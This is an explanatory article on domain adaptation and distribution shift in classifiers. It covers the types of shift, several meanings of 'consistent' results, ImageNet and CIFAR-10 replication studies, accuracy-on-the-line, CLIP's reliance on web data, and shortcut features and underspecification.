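# Domain adaptation and the consistency of classifiers across domains

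## Domains, shifts and what counts as a consistent result

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email or a chest X-ray, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Training chooses this function using labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct class someone has supplied. Labels are expensive, so the labelled examples often come from a different hospital, an older camera or a different genre of text than the data the classifier will be used on.

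Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a spam filter as their example. A provider trains the filter on a large collection of its current users' mail and wants to use it for a new user. People mostly agree on what spam is, so the existing mail should help in training a filter for the new user. But every user receives a different mix of mail, so the filter's accuracy on current users' mail may not predict its accuracy on the new user's.

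### Classifier, error and domain

A classifier's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new input, and its accuracy is one minus the error. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts heart disease from a cholesterol cut-off alone. Healthy people above the cut-off count as errors, and so do future patients below it. The number of each depends on the cholesterol levels and sizes of the two groups, so the same cut-off can have a different error in a different population.

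A domain is a distribution of inputs together with the rule or probabilities that assign labels to them. Ben-David and colleagues write it as a pair: a distribution D over inputs x, and a labelling function f, where f(x) is the probability that x belongs to the positive class. The source domain supplied the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the classifier will be used. For a classifier h that outputs 0 or 1, the source error is

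$$\varepsilon_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_S}\,|h(x) - f_S(x)|,$$

and the target error is the same expression with T in place of S. If a certain message is spam with probability 0.8, a filter that blocks it contributes 0.2 to the average at that point, and a filter that lets it through contributes 0.8. Some theoretical work uses a fixed rule instead, with exactly one correct label per input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats that as a special case and prefers label probabilities, because real data contain labelling noise and hidden causes.

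Developers usually keep back part of their labelled data and measure the error on it. There is a good reason to trust the result, within limits. If the n test examples are independent draws from one distribution, and nobody used them to choose the classifier, then Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

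of the true error. With 10,000 test messages and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

The "true error" in that guarantee is the error on the distribution that supplied the test messages. Kouw and Loog point out that the inequality limits how far an estimate can be from its own true value, but doesn't limit the error under another distribution. Testing on ten million held-out messages would therefore narrow the margin around the source error without providing any information about the error for the new user. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the filter misclassifies 2% of personal mail and 40% of newsletters. If newsletters make up 5% of the current users' mail, the source error is 3.9%. For a new user whose mail is half newsletters, the error is 21%, even though the filter has not changed.

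### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions of inputs and labels. A joint probability can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and researchers usually classify shifts by which factor has changed.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes, but the label probabilities for a given input, p(y | x), stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The newsletter example is also covariate shift.

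Label shift changes p(y) but not p(x | y), so the classes occur in different proportions while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still used during a January outbreak. Pneumonia is more common in January, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

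Concept shift means that the same input has different label probabilities in the two domains. In Kouw and Loog's example, a classifier predicts whether a flu patient will have complications, and the definition of a complication later widens. The same patient record is then more likely to have a positive label.

The terminology for dataset shift is inconsistent. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists "prior probability shift", "target shift", "global drift" and several other names for label shift. "Concept shift" has more than one meaning. In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), it also covers the case where the class proportions stay fixed and the appearance of each class changes.

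Apart from the inconsistent naming, the definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap, because label shift usually changes p(y | x) too. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. Before an outbreak, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.8%. During the outbreak, when 5% have it, the probability is 30%. The definition of concept shift, read literally, covers this case. Kouw and Loog separate the two by requiring, for concept shift, that the inputs have the same distribution in both domains. The outbreak doesn't meet this requirement because more people cough.

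Covariate shift and label shift can hold together only in special cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions the case where the input fully determines the label. Then p(y | x) cannot change, and a change in class proportions fits both descriptions. Real domains often differ in several ways at once, and then none of the three pure types applies.

### What unsupervised domain adaptation has to work with

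Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled data from the source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain. For the spam filter, the source data are the current users' messages, labelled as spam or legitimate, and the target data are the messages in the new user's unlabelled inbox. The problem is easier if the new user has labelled a few messages, a case Ben-David and colleagues also analyse. The baseline for every method is the source-only model, a classifier trained on the source labels with no adaptation.

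The unlabelled inbox provides information about the target's p(x) but, by itself, none about its p(y | x). Two new users could have identical inboxes even if one regards as spam exactly what the other wants to keep. A filter with 10% error for one would then have 90% error for the other, and nobody could tell from the unlabelled mail which user is which. This is why Lipton and colleagues call the task impossible without assumptions about what the two domains share, and why Kouw and Loog conclude that nobody can adapt to concept shift without labelled target data.

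Covariate shift and label shift are the two standard assumptions that make domain adaptation possible. Choosing between them takes outside knowledge. Both appear in unlabelled data as a change in p(x), and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, in the setting it studies, data alone cannot distinguish them. The choice is usually based on causal direction. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

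### Four meanings of "consistent"

Suppose a developer reports that a classifier's results are consistent across two domains. That could mean any of the following:

- The accuracy is the same in both.
- The individual predictions are the same, input by input. Checking this takes matched cases, such as one patient scanned on two machines, or two classifiers run on one set of inputs.
- The ranking is equally good: positive cases get higher scores than negative ones as reliably as before. The common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one.
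- The calibration is the same. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability 0.3, 30% are positive, and likewise for every other value.

People tend to slide from one of these to another, and the inference is usually invalid.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different predictions for many individuals. When there are only two classes, they disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. If each has 90% accuracy and their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on 10% + 10% = 20% of inputs. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove more generally that if the best classifier has error R, a classifier with error at most R + ϵ can contradict it on at most a fraction 2R + ϵ of inputs. In ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, they found a linear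 classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which near-best classifier was chosen. People assessed by such a system have good reason to care about this dependence, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

High raw agreement can mislead too, since accurate classifiers agree often just by being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compare the observed agreement (both right or both wrong) with the agreement expected from independent mistakes. For two classifiers at 90% the expected figure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, against a minimum of 80%. Their measure, error consistency, is

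$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

which is 0 at chance level and 1 when the mistakes fall on exactly the same inputs. Agreement of 95% sounds close to perfect, but in this case it gives κ of about 0.72. Using this measure, Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks make mistakes much like one another's, while on line drawings their overlap with human mistakes was close to chance. One caution applies when accuracy drops in a new domain: *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ cannot be high between classifiers of very different accuracy, so a low value may reflect nothing more than the gap in accuracy.

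It is even easier for a classifier to rank cases well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score a classifier produces leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so the AUROC is identical. But probabilities that were right before are now wrong, and with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags nobody. Conversely, a classifier that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. Two classifiers can also make the same yes-or-no predictions but assign different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows such a pair, in which one classifier gives a particular case a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%.

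Which kind of consistency matters depends on the use. A clinic that reviews the 50 highest-scoring patients each week needs consistent ranking, while one that treats everybody above a 30% risk needs consistent calibration. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* makes the same distinction for models of antibiotic resistance. A fixed threshold may need adjusting even when the ranking is excellent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports an AUROC of 0.98 both on past data and in live use, yet the team had to move the threshold after about two weeks because the system was recalling too many women.

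### When positives fall from 50% to 5%

A change in class proportions is enough to pull these meanings apart. Consider a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of positive cases) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of negative cases). Half the cases in the source domain are positive, and 5% in the target domain. Under label shift the sensitivity and specificity carry over unchanged. Lipton and colleagues give the short proof: a prediction depends on the class only through the input, and the inputs within each class are distributed as before. For 1,000 cases in each domain:

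| | Source, 50% positive | Target, 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Negatives cleared | 450 of 500 | 855 of 950 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive calls that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |
| Negative calls that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 855 of 860 (99.4%) |

Accuracy is unchanged, but a positive call that was nearly certain to be right in the source domain is probably wrong in the target domain. If the classifier assigned a probability of 0.9 to its positive calls, it was calibrated in the source domain and is badly overconfident in the target domain. Its ranking quality is unchanged because the AUROC also depends only on the distribution within each class.

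Accuracy stays steady here because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. With 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, it would fall from 90% to 85.5% in the target domain. Even 90% is unimpressive in that domain, where a classifier that labels every case negative is 95% accurate.

González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two samples with different class proportions. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on 30 medical image tasks. They took networks validated on balanced test sets and resampled separate held-out images until the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration generally got worse as the proportions moved away from balance. Without recalibration, accuracy differed from its original value by as much as 0.18, and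 the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, by as much as 0.46. AUROC and the average of sensitivity and specificity stayed reliable. Recalibrating can repair the damage to calibration if one can estimate the new proportions, but Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers that had used the same datasets mentioned it.

This problem is most serious in screening for rare disease. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report on a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition whose patients have regular check-ups because a few of them develop cancer. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920. On the full test set, where about 12% of the 26,408 images were positive, 32% of its positive calls were correct at the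 threshold that detected 90% of the positives. The organisers then resampled the positives to one for every hundred negatives, roughly the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. At the same 90% detection rate, 3.5% of the positive calls were correct.

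## How well accuracy holds on data that resemble the training data

A held-out test's guarantee about accuracy applies to new examples from the same distribution. Nobody can still draw such examples for a published benchmark, so the closest substitute is to repeat the procedure that produced the originals. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for two image benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new images.

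### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small images in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues went back to the original source of each dataset. For CIFAR-10, this was a larger collection called Tiny Images. For ImageNet, it was the photo-sharing site Flickr, where they considered only photographs uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals. They also matched the mix of search keywords within each class.

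Most images found this way don't match the keyword, so people have to filter them. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the job that student labellers had done for the original dataset. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw grids of 48 images and selected those that belonged to a named class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the fraction who selected it is the image's selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the team could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in each original class and choose ten new images per class to match that distribution.

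The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the first and by 11 to 14 points on the second. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
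| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, since the 95% margin on 10,000 images is at most one point. Yet the models' accuracy ranking stayed almost the same, with AlexNet 64th on both versions of ImageNet. On both datasets, the relationship between original and new accuracy is close to linear. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy is about 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.63 to 1.76 for the slope. On ImageNet, the slope is 1.11, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.19.

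### Why the drop is probably not overfitting

When the results came out, the obvious explanation was overfitting to the test set. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if nobody used the test examples to choose the classifier, and researchers had broken that condition for years by tuning their models against the same benchmark images. Some of the reported progress might therefore have come from fitting quirks of those images.

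The slopes are evidence against the idea that tuning on the old test set inflated the scores. If it had, the newest models' scores should be the most inflated, because those models came after more rounds of tuning. A one-point gain on the old test set would then bring less than a point on the new one, and the slope would be below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1 on both benchmarks. They acknowledge that the slope would look the same if tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Ruling that out would require a test set drawn from exactly the original distribution, which doesn't exist.

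A slope above 1 also sounds like good news about robustness, as if better models coped better with new data. This depends on the scale. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which every image has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

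$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

The function Φ⁻¹ is called the probit. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it spreads out accuracies near 100%. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier moves down by the same distance on this scale. A uniform shift of 0.45 takes 98.4% to 95.5% and 85.6% to 73.0%, which matches the CIFAR-10 results almost exactly. The same shift causes a smaller drop in accuracy near 100%, so the steep slope doesn't require better models to be more robust beyond this effect.

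After the change of scale, the CIFAR-10 results are still evidence against growing overfitting, because new and old models shifted equally. The evidence is slightly weaker on ImageNet, where the shift is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best network. That difference barely exceeds sampling error, but it is in the direction overfitting would produce.

### Harder images

Recht and colleagues favor the explanation that the new images were slightly harder, and they showed how sensitive accuracy is to the cleaning step. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. One contained only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. The other contained the ten most-selected images in each class, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. On the matched set, it was 11.8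 points lower. All three sets came from the same source and had correct labels, yet accuracy varied between them by about 14 points, roughly the spread among all the convolutional networks they tested that outperformed AlexNet.

The matched set was harder than the original, even though it was meant to have the same selection frequencies. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the difference to noise in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Suppose a Flickr candidate has an observed selection frequency of 75%. Most candidates are poor images, so this one is more likely to be a mediocre image whose frequency was overestimated than a good image whose frequency was underestimated. An original ImageNet image with the same observed frequency comes from a pool that had already passed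 a quality filter, so its true frequency is probably higher. Matching on observed frequency therefore pairs ImageNet images with worse Flickr images.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Someone flips each coin ten times in a pile of two-headed coins and a pile of fair ones, then keeps only those fair-pile coins that land heads every time, along with all the two-headed coins. The two groups now have identical recorded flips, but ten more flips would separate them. Using a simplified model, the researchers show that matching with n workers produces a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered Flickr one. With ten workers and illustrative parameters, about 29% of the "matched" set still follows the Flickr distribution.

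Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the first measurement the new images had averaged slightly higher, 73% against 71%. After correcting for the difference, they estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. The estimate depends on the method. Simple reweighting with the new measurements leaves 5.7 points unexplained and a standard bias correction leaves 4.6, though they argue that both figures are too high. The correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, whose new test set was built without matching selection frequencies.

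This changes the explanation for the ImageNet drop more than its practical meaning. The models were still less accurate on those 10,000 photographs. Most of the loss came from a shift in difficulty so small that a careful team trying to avoid it got its direction wrong.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the new images were also harder for people. Five people, all of them authors, trained on the 1,000 classes and then each labeled 2,000 images, half from the original set and half from the rebuilt one, shuffled together. Any valid label counted as correct, because many ImageNet photographs contain several objects. Each person's accuracy differed by less than one point between the two sets, and the best scored 97.3% on the original images and 96.5% on the new ones. All the models still lost 5 to 8 points, including one trained on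 a billion Instagram images, which fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that the new images are harder for people to recognise, because selection frequency reflects the judgement of Mechanical Turk workers moving quickly through a grid, while Shankar's labellers had studied the class distinctions for months. An image can put off some casual workers and still be clear to a trained person. The human accuracies have margins of error of about one to two points on each test set, and three of the five labellers had seen the images during an earlier annotation round, although they took a six-month break before training. Even so, the comparison shows that a classifier can have nearly the same accuracy on both sets, and that the models of 2020 were more sensitive to the change than a trained person.

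### One line for many models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether the regular pattern in the rebuilt test sets also appears under larger shifts. They trained models on a source domain, measured each model's accuracy on source and target test data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit axes. In all they used more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks.

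On many shifts the points fall almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet and 0.991 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a different benchmark with the same classes. It was 0.984 for satellite images, with models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested on the worst-performing world region in 2016 to 2018. Changing the network size, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

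The line usually lies well below the diagonal on which source and target accuracy would be equal. So accuracy isn't consistent across the two domains, but the loss is predictable. For a developer this is useful in two ways. If a line holds, the model with the best source accuracy is also the best choice for the target domain, and a few models with known target accuracy are enough to predict the rest. However, somebody has to locate the line first, which ordinarily takes labelled target data. (Agreement between models can sometimes stand in for the labels.)

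Why should such different models obey one line? Miller and colleagues give an answer for a simple case. There are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. In the source domain the inputs of class y follow a normal distribution centred at yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

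In the target domain, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random shift. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, so the directions are almost perpendicular, the second term nearly vanishes, and all the classifiers lie close to the line.

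The derivation requires the classifier to be unrelated to the shift, so its conclusion may fail when the two are related. An adversary who picks the shift after seeing the classifier breaks this condition. Pretraining, which means training first on other, usually larger data, may also break it. If those data contain information about the target domain, the model can end up above the line. Miller and colleagues observed this kind of dependence when models had to identify animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at new locations. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife images. On the satellite task, pretraining improved accuracy on both domains but left the models on the same line.

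How well the line fits also depends on how the noise is correlated across pixels. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, equally strong in every direction, R² fell to 0.44. Such noise changes the pattern of correlations between pixels, which the simple model assumes is fixed up to a scale factor. When they used noise with the same correlations as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. The model is very simplified but predicted this difference correctly, although it doesn't explain why fog effects preserve the line and plain noise doesn't.

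### Where the line vanishes or reverses

Source and target accuracy have no useful linear relationship on Camelyon17, a medical dataset of small tissue patches in which the task is to detect tumour. The target patches come from a hospital that contributed no training data and whose staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% source accuracy, Miller and colleagues found target accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Source accuracy would therefore be almost no help to a hospital choosing between two such models. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, and heavily altering the training images only reduced it.

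The correlation between source and target accuracy can also be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report several real datasets on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. They point out that studies of new domains often measure target accuracy only for the models with the best source accuracy. Where the correlation is negative, this excludes the models with the best target accuracy before anybody has tested them, so these studies can't discover the negative correlation.

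*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true class, can be enough to make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative. To fit a mislabelled example, a model has to use something other than the features that determine the class. Relying on nuisance features may do little harm while they vary as they did in training, but much more once their distribution shifts. The paper proves a lower bound on the target error for linear classifiers and reproduces the effect on real data. It adds that shortcuts, features that predict the label in the source domain but not in general, can have a similar effect when a model learns them instead of the more complex signal.

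A good fit may be an artefact of classifiers that predict the same class for everyone. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with different states as the domains. They turned each record into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into a list of numbers, and trained classifiers on those numbers. Many of the classifiers collapsed, meaning they predicted only one class. A collapsed classifier's accuracy equals that class's share of the population, so all classifiers that collapse to the same class land on a single point in the plot. Across 4,615 model configurations, they found that a large cluster of these classifiers away from the other models could raise R² without any model having learned something that carries over between domains. Their examples come from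 five states and Puerto Rico and were chosen to illustrate the failure, so they don't show how common it is. But checking the predicted class proportions before trusting a high R² takes very little effort.

### Are the new domains new to web-trained models?

All of this assumes that we can tell the source domain from the target domain, which has become difficult for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns from captioned images to represent both images and text as lists of numbers, called embeddings, with each image close to its matching text. To classify a photograph, we compare its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and pick the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the task.

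CLIP does very well on test sets that researchers designed to be new domains for ImageNet models. One of them, ImageNet-Sketch, contains drawings of ImageNet's classes, but drawings are common on the web. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data. It correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had duplicates there, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

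To test whether these similar images were responsible for CLIP's accuracy, the researchers removed them and trained the model again. They started from about 200 million web images, plus ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and left the sketches no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for models trained only on ImageNet predicts about 14% for a model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The researchers concluded that close matches in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

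A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by a partly overlapping team, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. The team removed drawings as a category rather than particular images. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural (photographs and realistic renders), renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) or ambiguous. They then trained a classifier to sort the rest, setting it strictly enough that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural were natural. This gave them 57 million natural images, on which they trained CLIP from scratch. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, because several rendition sets contained photographs and vice versa.

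On the cleaned rendition sets, CLIP trained only on natural images averaged 17.8% accuracy, while CLIP trained on 57 million images picked at random from the same web collection averaged 39.6%. Worse training data in general can't explain the gap, because the first model was slightly better on natural test images, at 39.7% against 37.0%. The strict filter had also discarded many ambiguous images, but their absence is unlikely to explain the gap, because replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8% without restoring any of the ambiguous ones.

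The two experiments seem to disagree because they removed different things. For a test sketch of a dog, the first experiment deleted the web images that most resembled it, mainly other sketches of dogs, but kept sketches of cats, chairs and aeroplanes. Using its classifier, the later team found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier team's pruned data, more than 11 million, were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. A model trained on those data could learn what dogs look like from photographs, learn how drawings represent objects from drawings of other things, and combine the two.

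These results are compatible. CLIP doesn't need to have seen a near-copy of the test image, but it gets much of its accuracy on drawings from having seen many drawings. Recognising a drawing without having seen a near-copy is a real form of generalisation, but not generalisation to a new domain, which is what people usually took the ImageNet-Sketch score to show. Training on photographs alone still teaches the model something about drawings. Its 17.8% accuracy is far above chance, and the later team found that models with more natural images in training needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The gap between the two training regimes was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs alone won't close it, though commercial models train on far larger collections than either team could test.

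Sorting a whole web collection by style takes a lot of work, and most shifts have no clear style to sort by. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divide the test data instead. They study domain generalisation, in which a developer trains on several labelled source domains and gets no data from the target, not even unlabelled inputs. Current methods usually start with CLIP and fine-tune it (continue its training) on the source domains.

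Before fine-tuning, Teterwak and colleagues compute how close each test image's embedding is to the embedding of its correct label. This alignment score turned out to predict accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the web data. They discarded images with very low scores, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high ones, which often had the class name written in them. Then they split the rest at a score of 0.21, the point where accuracy began to climb steeply. Average accuracy over five collections of datasets was:

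| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the source domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes labelled target data | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse on images it already handled well. CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its pretrained state during fine-tuning, avoided this and gained 9 points over unmodified CLIP on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly preserve what the model learned in pretraining and learn little new from the source domains.

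The drop from 84.7% to 57.1% overstates how much accuracy depends on resemblance to the training data. The alignment score measures how well CLIP already matches an image to its true label, so an image can score low because it is difficult as well as because it is unfamiliar. Objects in low-scoring images tend to be smaller, for example, and even the model trained with labelled target data was 15 points less accurate on these images. A fairer measure is how far accuracy falls below that model's, which is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Much of this gap comes from a single collection of wildlife-camera photographs, TerraIncognita. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood was right 19.9% of the time, and the model trained with labelled target data 83.2%. Without TerraIncognita, the gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points. The gap is still larger on poorly aligned images,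 but most benchmark "target domains" pose little difficulty for a model already trained on web data.

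## Why a classifier that passes on similar data fails in a new domain

Training favours any feature that predicts the label in the source data, including features that stop predicting it elsewhere.

### An example with two features

Suppose two classes are equally common and every input has two yes-or-no features. Feature A matches the label 80% of the time in every domain. Feature B matches it 95% of the time in the source domain but only 30% of the time in the target domain. Within each class, the two features are independent.

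The choice between following A and following B affects a classifier's prediction only when the two features disagree. In the source domain, B is right and A is wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, while A is right and B is wrong with probability 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Following B is therefore correct in 0.19/0.23 = 83% of disagreements, so the best source classifier always predicts the label that B indicates.

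This classifier is 95% accurate in the source domain, and testing it on any new source sample will give the same figure to within sampling error. In the target domain, it is 30% accurate. A classifier that followed A would be 80% accurate in both domains, but a developer who chooses by source accuracy will reject it because it scores 15 points lower there. A larger training set only makes training more certain to settle on B.

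Ranking and calibration also fail. If the classifier outputs the correct source probabilities, it gives its answer a probability of 99% when the features agree and 83% when they disagree. In the target domain, those answers are right 63% and 10% of the time. The AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.43, which is worse than random ordering.

Feature B is a shortcut that predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target. The example involves concept shift for a classifier that reads both features, because the same pair of values has different label probabilities in the two domains. If a classifier reads only A, the example involves no shift.

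Unlabelled target data would show that A and B agree less often, on 38% of inputs compared with 77% in the source, but not which feature has become less reliable. The target inputs would look exactly the same if B still matched the label 95% of the time and A had dropped to 37%, in which case following B would be right.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of problem a structural failure, meaning that the best source classifier has to use the misleading feature. The paper gives the real example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so using them improves source accuracy. But a classifier meant to help with the diagnosis has to work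 on lesions that nobody has marked yet.

### Training runs that tie on source data

If the example is changed only so that A matches the label 95% of the time in every domain, following A and following B are equally accurate on the source data. When the features disagree in those data, each is right half the time. The source data therefore give no reason to prefer either feature, but in the target domain following A gives 95% accuracy and following B gives 30%.

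D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do about equally well on held-out source data. The random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's initial weights, may determine which one a developer gets. To test for this, they trained a ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a run's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

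Average accuracy on the pixelated images was 19.7%, and every run lost more than half of its accuracy. Underspecification explains why some runs did better than others, but all of them shared most of the loss.

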